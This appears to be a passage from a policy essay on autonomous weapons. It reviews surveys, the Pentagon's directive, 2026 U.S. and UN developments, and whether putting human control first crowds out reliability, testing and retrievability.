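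People's reasons had less to do with civilians than those percentages suggest. Among respondents who would use the weapons, 101 chose protecting their own troops as the reason and 79 chose protecting enemy civilians. Of the 107 who would not, 51 said it was against human dignity for machines to kill people, and only 13 mentioned technical failure. These 107 refused even though the weapons would cause fewer casualties in the scenario, so it is not surprising that they mostly gave reasons of principle.

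### Two expert panels on protecting soldiers

In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) examined whether discussion would change experts' judgements. They invited 33 experts, 14 of whom joined one of two online panels, with six people in one and eight in the other. Twelve produced usable results: three from the Dutch defence ministry, one from a non-governmental organisation, four researchers, two policymakers and two people from industry.

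In the scenario, an armed drone was protecting soldiers who were clearing a road of bombs. It detected movement behind a rock 300 metres from them. The experts listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses by how acceptable they were. They then discussed which values each response supported or threatened, and ranked the responses again.

| Option | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
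|---|---|---|
| The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| It also identifies three enemy fighters by their faces with 99% confidence and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| It recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| It also identifies the three fighters with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
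| None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The experts ranked the two options that required permission above the two automatic ones. But they ranked "none of these options is acceptable" last, so the panels as a whole did not reject autonomous attack outright. Some experts listed "late response to threat" among the disadvantages of human control.

Discussion changed only the order of the two automatic options. The experts preferred the drone without facial recognition before the discussion and the one with it afterwards. Most said they had not changed their rankings or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum think some may have changed them unconsciously, but chance is just as plausible. With 12 people, one or two different answers could reverse a close ranking, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between.

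The discussion is more informative than the rankings. Military participants took the 99% confidence as a sign that the drone was more reliable. A computer vision expert thought it was too uncertain, and also thought that facial recognition made the system harder to understand. Another participant was uncomfortable with the recognition software because of privacy concerns. Improving a drone's stated accuracy might therefore reassure soldiers but worry engineers.

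The 99% figure also leaves out how often a commander would correctly approve or refuse an attack, and how many soldiers would be hurt while the drone waited for an answer. The panel needed this information to judge the trade-off but was not given it. Panel members may have preferred to require permission because they valued human control for its own sake, or because they expected a commander to catch the machine's errors. Experiments on human review suggest that this expectation is sometimes wrong.

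### From described weapons to real ones

Across these studies, people usually preferred a person to make the decision when they had no reason to expect better results from an autonomous weapon. In the United States and three other countries, lower risk to civilians made people more willing to let a machine decide, and Japanese respondents who expected fewer civilian casualties were also much more willing. The Australian participants' comments fit this pattern, since many wanted human control to prevent mistakes.

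The studies disagree most about dignity. In Japan, it was the most common reason for refusing the weapons, and the Dutch defence staff thought a human-operated drone respected dignity more than an autonomous one. But in the American survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and by a piloted one, although 41% thought the autonomous killing was less ethical. People may mean different things by the word, so even if many of them mention dignity, that does not show how many would refuse a safer machine.

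It is also unclear how far serving troops agree with civilians. The American troops in Carpenter's 2013 study and the Dutch staff in Verdiesen's 2017 study were wary of autonomous weapons, but both studies were done before the war in Ukraine made drones and jamming part of many soldiers' daily work. A pilot who has lost dozens of drones to jamming might now be more willing to let one finish an attack alone, or might have seen enough software failures to be less willing.

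Even a perfect survey would measure only people's attitudes to a weapon as described. The American participants were told which drone made fewer mistakes, but an armed force would have to establish this through testing. If a piloted drone misidentified its target in 15% of strikes and an autonomous one in 10%, testers would need results from nearly 700 strikes by each drone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know who was hit, which is often hard to establish after a real attack. People who would give up human control for a safer weapon are therefore relying on evidence that others must produce and that they may never see themselves.

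## What official rules require, and whether they put human control first

Governments decide how much of that evidence an armed force must produce before it uses a weapon. Both the American policy on autonomous weapons and the elements that governments agreed at the United Nations in September 2026 give human control a special place, but neither ranks it above everything else. If they did, they would let a well-supervised weapon into service even if nobody had tested it properly.

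### The Pentagon's directive of 2023

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets policy for autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its first policy clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Later clauses cover testing, limits, failures and the operator's screen.

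| What the directive requires | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment | Human control |
| Testers check hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Verifiability |
| The weapon attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else stops or asks an operator | Human control, through limits set in advance |
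| The weapon is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small | Reliability |
| The relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and its data | Verifiability |
| Trained operators understand the controls, see the weapon's status and can deactivate its functions | Human control |
| Safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cyber security protect the weapon | Reliability |
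| After the weapon enters service, its owners watch for changes that call for new tests | Verifiability |

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the "appropriate" standard was deliberately vague, because the right level of human judgment depends on where the weapon operates. The standard does not require constant control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea might meet it by choosing the area and the hour, but that might not be enough over a harbour full of ferries.

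Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Each review covers seven points. Human judgment is first on both lists, which gives some support to the view that control takes priority. But the officials must confirm every point, including test plans at the first review and test results at the second, so a weapon needs both adequate testing and a design that leaves commanders room for judgment.

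The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", and the standard of proof depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do. One official must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them. In this respect it is looser than the landmine rules, which fix maximum failure rates.

Human control exempts some weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. These weapons must still pass tests, but fewer senior people look at the results. The exemption makes sense if operators catch the weapon's mistakes, but the Patriot crews of 2003 failed to catch theirs.

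In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. This removes the officials' checks on both human judgment and testing, so the waiver does not protect human control at the expense of the other requirements.

### When a weapon must stop or ask

The clause on time and area comes closest to choosing between the properties, because it puts the limits that people set in advance above completing the strike. Suppose 100 weapons reach their time limit without finding a target, and the data link works 85% of the time, as in the invented example of 1,000 strikes. About 85 can receive an operator's decision on whether to continue. The other 15 must break off, even if they would have found the right target a minute later.

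A weapon that loses its link, for example through jamming, may still attack if it is within its limits and officials have approved it for such use. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous, and requires no senior approval, if an operator has already chosen the target and the weapon only steers itself towards it, as some Ukrainian drones do in the last kilometre.

It is not always clear whether an operator has chosen the target. An example in Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a weapon that searches an area by itself could avoid the senior review because its targets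 were earlier seen as a group.

The Pentagon's definition of failure covers both halves of reliability. It lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty software. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition leaves officials to decide how many missed strikes to accept in order to prevent one wrong strike.

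Retrieving weapons gets the least attention. The 15 weapons that broke off are still armed, and no clause requires anyone to retrieve them or make them self-destruct. Anti-tamper mechanisms would make a captured weapon harder to exploit. Operators must also have a way to deactivate a weapon's functions, but this may require the communications link that was lost. The directive also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance.

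### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about bringing AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability comes first in that list and control last, though the order may not reflect priority.

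The published memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to the engineers' usual meaning. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. That resembles supervision with a veto more than approval of each strike, and it might even include repairing the software after a bad attack. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

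Another passage on control, about the companies that supply the software, requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A government could have full control of this kind and still field a weapon that no commander can stop.

The order also requires officials to propose standard methods for testing and verification within 120 days and to plan an AI test range. But they must also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and people under time pressure could easily mistake long trials for such a barrier. By the time of the order, the Pentagon had already cut more than half the civilian posts in its independent test office.

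A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. He mainly feared that badly tested weapons would hit American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases. An enemy might trick a weapon into such an attack so that the host country would close the base.

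The letter ends with six questions, which cover friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians and whether allies know which weapons are on their territory. Most are about reliability, and none is about how often a person will approve a strike. Gallego mentions human judgment as one of several safeguards, much as the directive does.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version that it has not published, so outsiders still have to work from the 2023 text.

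### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June, in an article that The Straits Times also published as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action, and describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

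The reason for this move from approval towards supervision is speed, but the passage comes in a chapter about the future and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for attacks in their area. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both the reply and the doctrine's chapter can be true, because the reply describes the present and the chapter describes the future. The reply does not cover weapons that attack automatically without AI, such as the Phalanx.

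Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This would give the reviewer a second source of information, which the Patriot crews lacked. The extra check would also take up some of the time that the doctrine is meant to save.

### The elements adopted at the United Nations

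Human control is more prominent in the UN talks, which governments hold under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

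Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the result the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The elements first describe the weapons they cover and affirm that the law of war applies to them. They require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with that law, and they specify how people are to exercise both. They also contain measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

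The requirement to understand a weapon's effects concerns predictability. Having an operator at a screen does not satisfy it if nobody can foresee what the weapon will do in a crowded town. In den Bosch did not mention reliability, testing or self-destruction by name, although the risk measures could include them. A Turkish statement on the last day of the talks shows that the text did require legal reviews of weapons.

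An earlier draft, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems), was more specific. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on targets, duration and area. It also included a rule against self-modification and provisions for deactivation or self-destruction. The deactivation and self-destruction provisions would have served retrievability, which the American directive barely addresses.

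The draft is a poor guide to the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report.

The wording on control also shifted. In September, both In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", a word order in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Campaigners had already noticed a trend. The title of a side event on 1 September included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", a reference to the older phrase "meaningful human control".

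The best evidence that policymakers put control first is how the chair arranged the draft. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he moved human judgement and control from a section on existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Another section began with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be removed because it wanted a binding treaty. At that stage, human control had a stronger legal basis than the measures in that section.

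Governments do not agree on what they have accepted, however. A government that wants an operator to approve each strike can accept the same sentence as one that wants only a lawful launch order. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia called human control important for obeying the law of war but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria insisted that people must always remain in control. In an earlier debate, according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the concept so that courts could determine who was responsible for a war crime.

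They settled more about which weapons the text describes. In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon counts if it chooses itself which objects to attack within a general class, but not if the attackers aim it at a particular formation they have identified. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them, while the UN description depends on what they can do, so the two can classify the same weapon differently. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but that an operator reportedly decides whether it attacks. The United States could treat such a drone as semi-autonomous, while the UN description might still cover it. A description based on capability is harder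 to evade by changing a software setting, although inspectors would still struggle to establish what the software can do.

### The review conference of November 2026

The elements went to a conference of the convention's member states, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the experts will advise in 2028 on whether to make the text a binding protocol or give it some other legal form. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

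Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. The mandate goes further than discussion because governments agreed to develop a text, but they did not promise to be bound by it.

The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have argued that existing law is enough. In September, Russia also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block what most others want.

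Most governments seem to want more, though the counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text and more than 95 that supported a treaty at the conference. The previous October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that vote did not commit them to a binding treaty in Geneva.

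The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, Anews reported. Before the experts' last session, ICRC (2026) had urged them to keep the existing elements and add both the ban on targeting people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. That rule would exclude a bridge that an army happens to be using.

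Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that postponing a treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The coalition complained that governments had shut campaigners and observers out of many discussions.

### Control in the rules and in public debate

Human control is more prominent in campaigners' statements than in what the rules require. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the UN draft for emphasizing the role of humans in the use of force. The introduction to Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) lists human control first among the things new rules should uphold, ahead of ethical standards and the protection of civilians.

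Even in the public debate, many demands for human control rest on doubts about reliability. The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it wanted people to make the final decision to use force, and it argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The first ban the ICRC proposes is on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Someone who demands control for these reasons could accept less of it over a weapon that had proved reliable, unlike a campaigner who thinks no machine should ever choose to kill a person.

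The American directive lists human control first but does not rank it above testing or reliability, since a weapon has to satisfy all the requirements. The UN elements come closer to putting control first, because control and human judgment are the core of what they require specifically of autonomous weapons. But the elements are not binding, and they also cover risk, predictability and accountability.

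None of these texts states how much of each property is enough. One programme could spend most of its money on the operator's screen and data link, and another on the seeker and its trials. Both might pass the Pentagon's review if officials found each one's weaker side sufficient.

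## The argument that putting human control first crowds out the rest

The argument that a weapon's makers can spend too much of its design budget on human control has five steps:

1. Governments and designers rank human control above the other properties.
2. Every weapon has a fixed design budget.
3. Control features use parts of that budget that reliability, verifiability and retrievability also need.
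4. Beyond some point, therefore, more control means less of the others.
5. That loss matters.

Anyone who accepts all five has a good reason to stop ranking control first.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude only that a focus on human control might overlook other values, which is a weaker claim. A committee with unlimited money can still forget to ask how a drone will get home, and adding an item to the agenda may be enough to fix that. Crowding out results from a limited budget, so it can happen even when the committee has asked every question.

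The survey by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues supports the weaker claim better, since participants wrote about getting the systems back even though the researchers had not offered that as an option. The researchers warn decision-makers that the values experts specify do not necessarily capture the public's concerns.

### Whether control comes first

Official rules emphasise human control but also require testing and reliability, so it is doubtful that governments rank control first. A defender of the argument can reply that attention matters as well as formal rank. If ministers and journalists always ask who approved a strike and never how many trials the weapon passed, a programme manager will expect a shortfall in human control to cause more trouble than a shortfall in testing.

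This argument is plausible, but if it is right, weapon programmes should be spending generously on operators and, as a result, too little on tests. The Pentagon did cut its test office, but the reasons it gave were speed and savings. Detailed spending records from weapon programmes would be better evidence than speeches, but armed forces seldom publish such records.

Even strong advocates of human control ask for more than an operator. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says that keeping meaningful control may require supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon, but also technical requirements for predictability and reliability, and limits on targets, time and area. The ICRC includes reliability because it connects what a person intends with what the attack does. If a commander approves a strike on a tank and the missile hits a farmhouse, her approval gave her little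 control over the result. An armed force that spent heavily on a control station but skipped reliability trials would therefore be ignoring the ICRC's advice.

### Whether the budget is fixed

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) calls for research money to improve the ethical performance of human decision-makers. He hopes that a treaty would steer future investment towards designs that help people act lawfully in war. If he is right, a shortage of money for human control results from political choices that governments can reverse.

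He may well be right about research over a decade, but an engineer who has to finish a particular drone by spring has less freedom. More money cannot give a small airframe unlimited lift or add seconds to an incoming missile's flight.

Spending more on each weapon can also mean buying fewer. Suppose an army has $1.2 million for one-way drones that cost $10,000 each, and an operator must approve every strike. With the figures from the invented example of 1,000 strikes, including a data link that works 85% of the time, 79% of the drones complete a correct strike. The army buys 120 drones and completes about 95 correct strikes.

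A link that works 97% of the time would raise the success rate to 90%. If it also raised the price to $12,000, the army could buy only 100 drones and would complete about 90 correct strikes. The better link increases each drone's chance of success by 14%, so on the same budget it increases the number of correct strikes only if it adds less than 14% to the price. A parliament could pay for 120 of the better drones, but the extra $240,000 would have to come from somewhere else.

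### When one feature serves several properties

Some control features also improve reliability and verifiability. An operator can use the same data link to approve an attack, recall a weapon and receive a record of what its sensors detected. In the example of 1,000 strikes, raising the link's availability from 85% to 97% reduces the number of armed weapons that nobody can reach from 150 to 30. It also adds 112 right strikes and leaves fewer gaps in the records.

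The programme could still have spent the money on something else. Suppose it can afford either the better link or better recognition software, which would raise the share of correct targets from 98% to 99%. An operator approves each strike whichever it buys.

| Upgrade | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Armed weapons out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 791 | 6.8 | 150 |
| Link works 97% of the time | 903 | 7.8 | 30 |
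| Software is right 99% of the time | 799 | 3.4 | 150 |

The link is much better for completing missions and recovering weapons, while the software halves the number of wrong strikes. Money spent on the link therefore improves one part of reliability, mission completion and recovery, but crowds out an improvement in the other, avoiding wrong strikes. An army attacking ships far from land might reasonably choose the link, but the software looks better for attacks near a crowded town.

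In the table, the army also gets the 112 extra correct strikes, while somebody near a target bears the risk of the one extra wrong strike. In her earlier work on value-sensitive design, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) similarly notes that the trigger catch on some pistols removes a delay that might have protected the person in front of the gun. She concludes that designers must ask whose values they are serving as well as which values.

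### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential list of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Each step up the list reduces the person's role, so designers who use it tend to assume that automation must reduce human control.

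In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that assumption and replaces the single list with two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control. A design can then score high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the exposure and steadies the picture by itself, but its owner chooses what to photograph and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

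His medical example is a pump that gives pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. In his preferred design, the patient squeezes a trigger when she wants more, software calculates a suitable dose, and the pump blocks requests that would cause an overdose. Hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks.

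These examples are encouraging, but phones and pain pumps operate in easier conditions than weapons do. The user is next to the device and can delete a bad photograph, and no enemy is jamming it. Shneiderman recommends letting people act in small steps that they can reverse, but they can't reverse a strike once the warhead has exploded.

He also makes an exception for defensive weapons, which he groups with airbags and pacemakers as systems that must act too fast for anyone to intervene. He says such systems need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. For a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, this favours spending on trials rather than on an approval button.

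More importantly, Shneiderman shows that control need not come at the expense of automation, which does not address the argument that control crowds out the other properties. A drone's makers could give it excellent recognition software and an excellent operator screen and still run out of money for tests. Shneiderman accepts that designing interfaces usually involves trade-offs, and that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy.

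His framework's warning about excessive human control is more useful. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Engineers could similarly design a weapon to block an operator's order to attack outside the area her commander has set. This would take control from the operator to enforce the commander's limits.

### Control as a means to reliability

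If people want human control only to prevent mistakes, a sensible designer would stop spending money on it once the same money would prevent more mistakes elsewhere.

Anthropic made this kind of objection to fully autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that the Trump administration threatened to end the company's contract unless it allowed unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow the technology to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

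In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted. He added that nobody could rely on fully autonomous weapons to show the judgement of trained troops without oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

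Amodei does not rank control above reliability, and someone who holds his view has no motive to let one crowd out the other.

The statement is one side's account of a contract dispute, and Anthropic had both its reputation and revenue at stake. Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy, told Schneider that the company's position was reasonable and that it was probably right about the limits of large language models. He also said that the Pentagon was neither using these models to power autonomous weapons nor talking about doing so, and he therefore considered the dispute needless.

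Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind. Anyone who demands human control because weapons are unreliable should say how reliable they would have to be, for instance by specifying a number of trials in stated conditions. Without such a standard, the Pentagon cannot know when the objection will end, and Amodei's company could keep raising it or drop it whenever that suited its business.

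### When claims of reliability crowd out control

The crowding-out argument applies equally in reverse. If designers rank reliability first and the budget is fixed, they may spend less on operators, data links and training. In the Australian survey, some participants gave up control for batteries and others did the opposite. One participant explained, "I had better sensitivity and reliability, so it doesn't need personal input". That is sensible if the extra equipment works as hoped, but the participant had no test results for the equipment they had bought.

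Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. He writes that its designers believed the system could not fail. They therefore left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The designers had taken control away from the pilots before anyone had shown that their confidence in the system was justified.

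A similar mistake is easy to make with a weapon. Suppose a company claims that its machine picks the right target 99.5% of the time, or 5 wrong strikes in 1,000. An operator with a perfect communications link who stops 60% of wrong proposals would prevent 3 of those 5. If she also refused 5% of the right proposals, she would block about 50 correct strikes, so a manager who believed the company's claim would probably remove her.

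If the machine is right only 98% of the time, removing the operator increases the number of wrong strikes from 8 to 20. Such a machine has about a 30% chance of getting through 60 trials without a failure. Testers would need 598 trials without a failure to support the company's claim at 95% confidence, so an army in a hurry could stop after 60 and remove the operator because of a lucky run.

*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, argues more broadly that the moral case for autonomous weapons too often rests on an idealised picture of them. A fair comparison would be between the machine an army can actually buy, with its bugs and jammed sensors, and soldiers as they actually behave. Defenders of human control likewise should not compare a real machine with an imaginary operator who is never tired.

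The article also argues that automating violence makes it more routine and weakens moral restraint in the people who order it. If so, an army could make fewer wrong strikes per 1,000 and still do more harm by ordering more strikes.

Confidence in a machine can also displace human control, at no financial cost. According to Schneider's summary, Horowitz sees the real danger less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. The operator and the link may still be there, but nobody uses them to question what the software reports.

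Some of these losses are hard to undo. An army can switch off a data link it no longer needs, but it cannot quickly fit one to thousands of drones built without antennas or retrain the operators it has dismissed. This is a reason to keep some human control while there is little evidence about a new weapon, though a weaker one where jamming is so heavy that weapons with a link rarely reach their targets.

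### Control over killing as a matter of dignity

Some people reject this kind of calculation because they hold that a machine must not decide to kill a person, however few mistakes it makes. Asaro derives this from the human rights to life and due process. He argues that individuals, armies and states have a duty not to let an automated process start lethal force unless a person has made a considered and informed decision, "in each and every case", that the force is legitimate.

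The ICRC, too, thinks it matters how someone dies as well as whether they die. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points and that machines cannot understand the value of a human life. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". This judgment about policing does not automatically apply to a battlefield, where soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

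The main objection is that results also matter to dignity. A family whose house is destroyed because a tired operator approved the wrong target may take little comfort from a human's involvement. According to the ICRC, the main ethical case for autonomous weapons is that greater precision and reliability might lead to fewer harmful consequences. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study financed by the Dutch defence ministry, describes a fierce debate over whether autonomy aids or undermines respect for dignity.

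Defenders of the dignity view can answer that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others. The disagreement is about whether letting a machine choose whom to kill is also wrong even when it saves lives, and counting mistaken strikes cannot settle that.

Another objection is that ordinary warfare often falls short of Asaro's standard. A gunner who fires shells at map coordinates doesn't consider each person there either. ICRC (2026) distinguishes the two cases because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The gunner's commander at least chose the place and time. This difference is real but shrinks if the autonomous weapon may attack only one small area for two minutes.

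Responsibility is a separate concern from dignity, although ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* treats human decisions as necessary for both. Horowitz starts from the principle that people are responsible for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. He then asks whether the weapon is at least as good as existing ones. A commander could take full responsibility for launching such a weapon without approving each strike, which would satisfy Horowitz but not Asaro.

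For weapons that attack people, the dignity view requires a person to approve each strike, with enough time and information to make a real decision. A weapon that lost its link to that person would have to hold fire. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that decisions made earlier cannot replace control during use, and that engineers may need to build autonomous systems to work at human speed. Armed forces would have to accept missed strikes as a result.

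The requirements can be looser for weapons that attack objects. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems of this kind, presumably including a ship's gun firing at missiles. The ICRC also considers the ethical concerns most serious when a weapon targets people, but it would limit attacks on objects too if destroying them put people at risk.

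The dignity view rules out certain designs, and the remaining ones must still be accurate, tested and recoverable, so designers can accept it without spending their whole budget on control. If nobody can build a good enough weapon that waits for approval, a supporter of this view can refuse to build any. The crowding-out argument depends on the army fielding some weapon. But refusing also has a drawback, since the army may send soldiers instead or use older, less accurate weapons.

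### Weighing, minimum thresholds and redesign

Engineers often face conflicts between values. A lighter car, for example, uses less energy, but saving weight makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) uses this example and describes four strategies for handling such conflicts. Slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, label them "Only the best", "Good enough", "Think again" and "Try harder".

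To find "only the best" design, engineers weigh the values on a common scale. For the invented weapon, they could decide how many right strikes they would give up to avoid one wrong one. If that number is w, the score of a design is:

Score = right strikes − w × wrong strikes

With the original link, which works 85% of the time, the best design depends on w.

| Right strikes given up to avoid one wrong one (w) | Best design |
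|---|---|
| Fewer than about 4 | The weapon attacks alone |
| About 4 to 49 | A person approves each strike, but the weapon attacks alone when the link is lost |
| More than 49 | A person approves each strike |

Weighing makes the disagreement precise, but it does not settle which number to choose. The formula also leaves out verifiability, retrievability and dignity unless someone assigns each a numerical value, and Asaro would refuse to assign one to dignity.

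Ranking the designs on each value, without saying how much better one is than another, does not avoid the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single ranking always decides the result. A rule that always puts human control first breaks that condition. It gives consistent answers, but it would prefer a tiny gain in control to an enormous gain in everything else.

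Designers can avoid both the exchange rate and the strict ranking by setting a minimum standard for each value and looking for a design that meets them all. For example, commanders might require at least 900 correct strikes, and lawyers might allow at most 8 wrong ones.

| Design | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks alone | 980 | 20 | No |
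| A person approves each strike, link works 85% of the time | 791 | 6.8 | No |
| A person approves each strike, but the weapon attacks alone when the link is lost | 938 | 9.8 | No |
| A person approves the target earlier in the flight, link works 95% of the time | 884 | 7.6 | No |
| A person approves each strike, link works 97% of the time | 903 | 7.8 | Yes |

The thresholds rule out all three original designs, and earlier approval falls 16 right strikes short. But if the link works 97% of the time, asking the operator every time satisfies both the commanders and the lawyers. This design has more human control than two of the original three, and it passes because money spent on the link made that control compatible with reliability.

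The thresholds also show where spending would be useless. With the original link, even an operator who never refused a right strike would allow only 833 of them, so no amount of training could raise the number to 900.

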